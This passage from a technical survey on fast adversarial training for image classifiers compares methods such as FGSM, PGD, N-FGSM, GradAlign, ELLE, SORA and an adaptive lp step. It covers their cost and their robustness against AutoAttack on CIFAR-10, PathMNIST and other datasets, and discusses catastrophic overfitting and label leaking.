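PGD training can correct a step that helps the network if its steps are small, but it takes much more computation than FGSM training. With $K$ steps, each batch needs $K$ gradient computations for the attack and one to update the parameters. FGSM training needs two in total, so seven-step PGD training needs four times as many. In *FastAT Benchmark*, PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

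Free adversarial training takes less computation than PGD training. It repeats every batch several times and uses each backward pass both to update the parameters and to improve the perturbation. In the same benchmark, it took about as long as FGSM training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3%, compared with 50.5% for the best version of PGD training.

### Perturbations from other networks

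Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to stop a network from weakening its own training attack. It works as follows.

1. Train several other networks in advance and freeze their parameters.
2. For each batch, choose either a frozen network or the network in training.
3. Compute a single-step perturbation on the chosen network.
4. Train on the perturbed images, along with clean ones, using the true labels.

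When the perturbation comes from a frozen network, the network in training can lower its loss only by classifying the image better, because it can't change the attack. The method also takes little extra computation once the other networks exist, because a frozen network's perturbation for a given image never changes and the trainer can compute it in advance.

The method has two main limits. First, it is designed to defend against attackers who don't have the network's parameters. On ImageNet, it made networks more accurate on perturbations transferred from other models but less accurate on single-step perturbations computed from their own gradients. Second, more elaborate transferred attacks could substantially reduce the networks' accuracy, as Tramèr and colleagues later acknowledged.

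Second, perturbations from frozen networks can still reveal the label. If they are computed using the true label, they encode it the same way throughout training, which could make the code easier to learn. Yu and colleagues showed in poisoning experiments how readily a network relies on such a fixed pattern. Using several different networks, or a step that doesn't need the true label, should reduce this risk.

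### Random starts and stronger noise

The usual random start clips the total change back to the budget. N-FGSM uses more noise and omits that clipping:

$$x_{adv} = x + \eta + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y_{true}))$$

1. Add uniform noise $\eta$ to every pixel value, usually up to twice the budget in either direction.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Take a full FGSM step from the noisy image.
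4. Clip the result only to the valid range of pixel values, and train on it.

A pixel can therefore end up three budgets away from its original value. The method still needs only two gradient computations per batch.

Mehouachi and Jabari compared these methods at several budgets. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column is their own method, explained below.

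| Budget | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | Adaptive $\ell_p$ step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At small budgets, plain FGSM doesn't collapse, and adding noise only lowers robustness. At 12/255 and above, a random start no longer prevents the collapse, but N-FGSM still does.

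The random start is unreliable at 8/255. In another set of runs by Mehouachi and Jabari, with the same network design and budget, networks trained with it had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the 35.8% in the table must come from different networks. The perturbation size at which the random start fails also depends on the data. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, networks trained with it scored 71.3% under PGD at 4/255 and 0.0% at 6/255.

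N-FGSM can also fail at 8/255. *SORA* reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 1.9% for N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Halving the FGSM step there raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8%.

The noise in N-FGSM probably helps by changing the point at which the attack computes its gradient, not by hiding the label. In the two-class linear example, the step isn't clipped, so it shifts the projection by the full 96, while the noise adds a random variation of only about 2. The label therefore remains easy to read from the perturbation.

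### Penalising a gradient that changes direction

GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\Omega = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)$$

Each entry of the noise $\eta$ is drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

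1. Compute an adversarial example using FGSM with a random start.
2. Compute the input gradients at the clean image and at the random point.
3. Add $\lambda\Omega$ to the loss on the adversarial example, usually with $\lambda = 0.2$.
4. Update the parameters to lower the sum.

The last step is slow because the penalty contains gradients, which the program has to differentiate again. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign took about 36,000 seconds, compared with about 28,600 for PGD training, and produced a less robust model.

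GradAlign's penalty measures how much the loss curves in random directions, but the loss may curve more in the direction the attack takes. This might be why GradAlign does poorly on PathMNIST. *SORA* tried five penalty strengths on that dataset, and the best gave only 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

ELLE reduces computation by using a penalty that doesn't require differentiating gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. It took about half as long as GradAlign in the benchmark but was much less stable. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.5% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures.

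### Changing the shape of the step

Whereas FGSM moves every pixel equally far, the $\ell_p$ step of Mehouachi and Jabari moves pixels with smaller gradients less. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$, the change to that pixel is

$$\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g \rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

At $q = 1$, which corresponds to an infinite $p$, the factor in brackets disappears and the formula is FGSM. At $q = 2$, the perturbation points exactly along the gradient. The adaptive version chooses $q$ separately for each image:

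$$q = 1 + \frac{\tau\sqrt{d / PR_1} - 1}{\Delta H}, \qquad \tau = \cos\big((1-\beta)\,\theta\big)$$

Here $PR_1$ is the participation ratio, $\Delta H$ is the entropy gap, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation, all as in the earlier discussion of concentrated gradients. The method's setting $\beta$ is the target fractional reduction in that angle.

Suppose the angle is 60 degrees, the entropy gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.04. The target angle is then 57.6 degrees, which gives a $q$ of about 1.07 and a $p$ of about 15. A pixel whose gradient is 1% of the largest moves about 72% as far as the pixel with the largest gradient.

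The calculation uses a gradient that FGSM already computes, so training took only 2% longer. Under the rules of *FastAT Benchmark*, the $\ell_p$ step alone reached 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, compared with 37.3% for plain FGSM.

Mehouachi and Jabari reached the often-quoted figure of 49.6% by combining a modified attack step with a noisy start and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's class scores before and after the attack step. They also trained a control with the noisy start and consistency term but an ordinary FGSM step. In one of the control's three runs, each with a different seed, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two runs averaged 49.3% under AutoAttack, only 0.3 points below the full combination.

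The $\ell_p$ step therefore added little robustness to the runs that stayed stable, though it raised clean accuracy by about 3 points. Its main benefit may be preventing collapses, but three seeds are too few to establish that. If each run with the combination also had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three would still stay stable about 30% of the time.

### Changing the size of the step

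SORA, short for Second-Order Adaptive method, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. It treats the loss along the FGSM direction $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ as a quadratic curve. If $g$ is the gradient before a step of size $\alpha$ and $g'$ is the gradient after it, the slopes along that direction are $\lVert g \rVert_1$ and $p^\top g'$. A quadratic's slope changes at a constant rate, so the peak is at

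$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

For example, the invented loss curve from the earlier discussion, $0.30 + 0.4t - 0.6t^2$, has a slope of 0.4 before the step and −0.8 after it. This gives $v = -2$, so the best step is one third of the original, which is where the curve peaks. If $v$ is 1 or more, the loss is rising at least as steeply after the step as before it, and the method takes the largest step allowed.

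Computing $g'$ before choosing the step would require an extra gradient. SORA avoids this by using information from earlier batches.

1. Add uniform noise within the budget and compute the gradient at the noisy image.
2. Move each pixel value in the FGSM direction by its own random amount, between 0 and the current $\alpha^*$.
3. Clip to the valid pixel range and train on the result. The same backward pass that updates the parameters also gives $g'$.
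4. Use $g'$ to update a running average of $v$, and set $\alpha^*$ for later batches.

In practice, the method replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, and caps $\alpha^*$ at twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, it therefore allows the largest step whenever the average $v$ is above about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step after the first few batches, so its adaptive part had almost no effect. It was also no more robust than N-FGSM. Under ten-step PGD, *SORA* reports 48.6% accuracy for its method and 48.7% for N-FGSM at 8/255, and 27.1% and 29.2% at 16/255. SORA kept more clean accuracy at 16/255, with 67.7% compared with 61.2% for N-FGSM.

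The difference is much larger on other datasets. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a variant of ResNet-18 at 8/255. N-AAER is N-FGSM with an added penalty on abnormal adversarial examples.

| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| N-AAER | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

The other methods in the PathMNIST comparison used their developers' recommended settings, so the comparison shows how well settings carry over between datasets. With stronger penalties, N-AAER reached 32.6% under ten-step PGD, and ELLE reached 44.2%, close to SORA's 45.6%. However, a method loses some of its speed advantage if its penalty has to be tuned for each dataset.

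The researchers attribute collapses partly to a lack of variety in the perturbations, but their ablation suggests that choosing the right step size matters more. On PathMNIST, removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.2 points, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it by 28.3 points.

### Accuracy and cost compared

Published scores for these methods often come from different networks and training schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* trained them all under the same rules, and Mehouachi and Jabari later added their method using the benchmark's code. The benchmark does not include SORA.

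The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation for CIFAR-10. The networks are ResNet-18s, or a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. Training time is measured on CIFAR-10, relative to FGSM.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% | 19.8% | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 1.47 |
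| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% | 19.9% | 1.31 |
| $\ell_p$ step, noisy start, consistency | 49.6% ± 0.2 | 26.4% | – | 1.42 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% | 17.9% | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% | 18.8% | 0.97 |
| $\ell_p$ step alone | 46.8% ± 0.1 | 24.3% | – | 1.02 |
| FGSM step, noisy start, consistency | 46.0% ± 5.9 | – | – | 1.40 |
| Random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% | 16.3% | 0.95 |
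| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1.00 |

NuAT, another consistency method, penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, measured across a whole batch. It has the highest single-step score on CIFAR-10 but the lowest score in the table on the other two datasets. LIET, which is designed to remove label patterns from the attack, stays within half a point of PGD training on all three datasets with less than half the computation. Both researchers behind the benchmark also helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

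The choice of baseline can change which method appears more robust. PGD training without weight averaging (a running average of the parameters) scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10, below N-FGSM with averaging. The 6-point gain from averaging accounts for the difference, so this comparison doesn't show that the single-step method is more robust than PGD.

For every run, the benchmark tests the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. If a network collapses late in training, the test uses an earlier version that was still robust, so plain FGSM may have collapsed despite its 37.3%. On CIFAR-100, the $\ell_p$ step alone scored 24.3% but collapsed after the selected checkpoint. The table therefore shows how robust each network was at its best, and someone using these methods would also have to monitor training and save checkpoints.

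Short experiments can miss a collapse. The control run that collapsed at epoch 37 would have looked stable if training had stopped at epoch 30. Mehouachi and Jabari also trained wide ResNets with the $\ell_p$ step for 200 epochs at 8/255 and 16/255, and saw a slow decline in robustness but no collapse on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-18 did collapse on CIFAR-100, so stability evidently depends on the network and settings.

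### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Comparing accuracy under FGSM and PGD helps indicate whether a remedy also stops label leaking, which AutoAttack accuracy doesn't show. *SORA* reports both accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks at perturbation budgets just below and above the 8/255 used in training.

| Training method | FGSM, 5/255 | PGD, 5/255 | FGSM, 9/255 | PGD, 9/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
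| FGSM | 91.3% | 0.0% | 58.1% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 62.8% | 61.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| GradAlign | 63.8% | 61.6% | 49.7% | 42.0% |
| SORA | 64.0% | 62.7% | 51.8% | 44.0% |
| PGD, ten steps | 64.1% | 63.1% | 50.9% | 45.9% |

Networks trained with N-FGSM and SORA scored about 79% and 80% on clean images, so FGSM clearly lowered their accuracy. With all four remedies, FGSM remained a reasonable substitute for PGD. Individual labels may still have leaked, but the large inflation seen after plain FGSM training was gone.

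Preventing a collapse doesn't show what causes it. It also doesn't show whether a remedy stops the attack from revealing the label or only stops the network from using it. GradAlign may do the latter by making the loss more nearly linear.

Running the random-label test of He and colleagues throughout training with each remedy could help show whether the remedy hides the label or prevents the network from using it. If a network with a nearly linear loss never began to follow the attack's label, but a separate model could still predict that label from the perturbation, the remedy would have worked by preventing the network from using the label.
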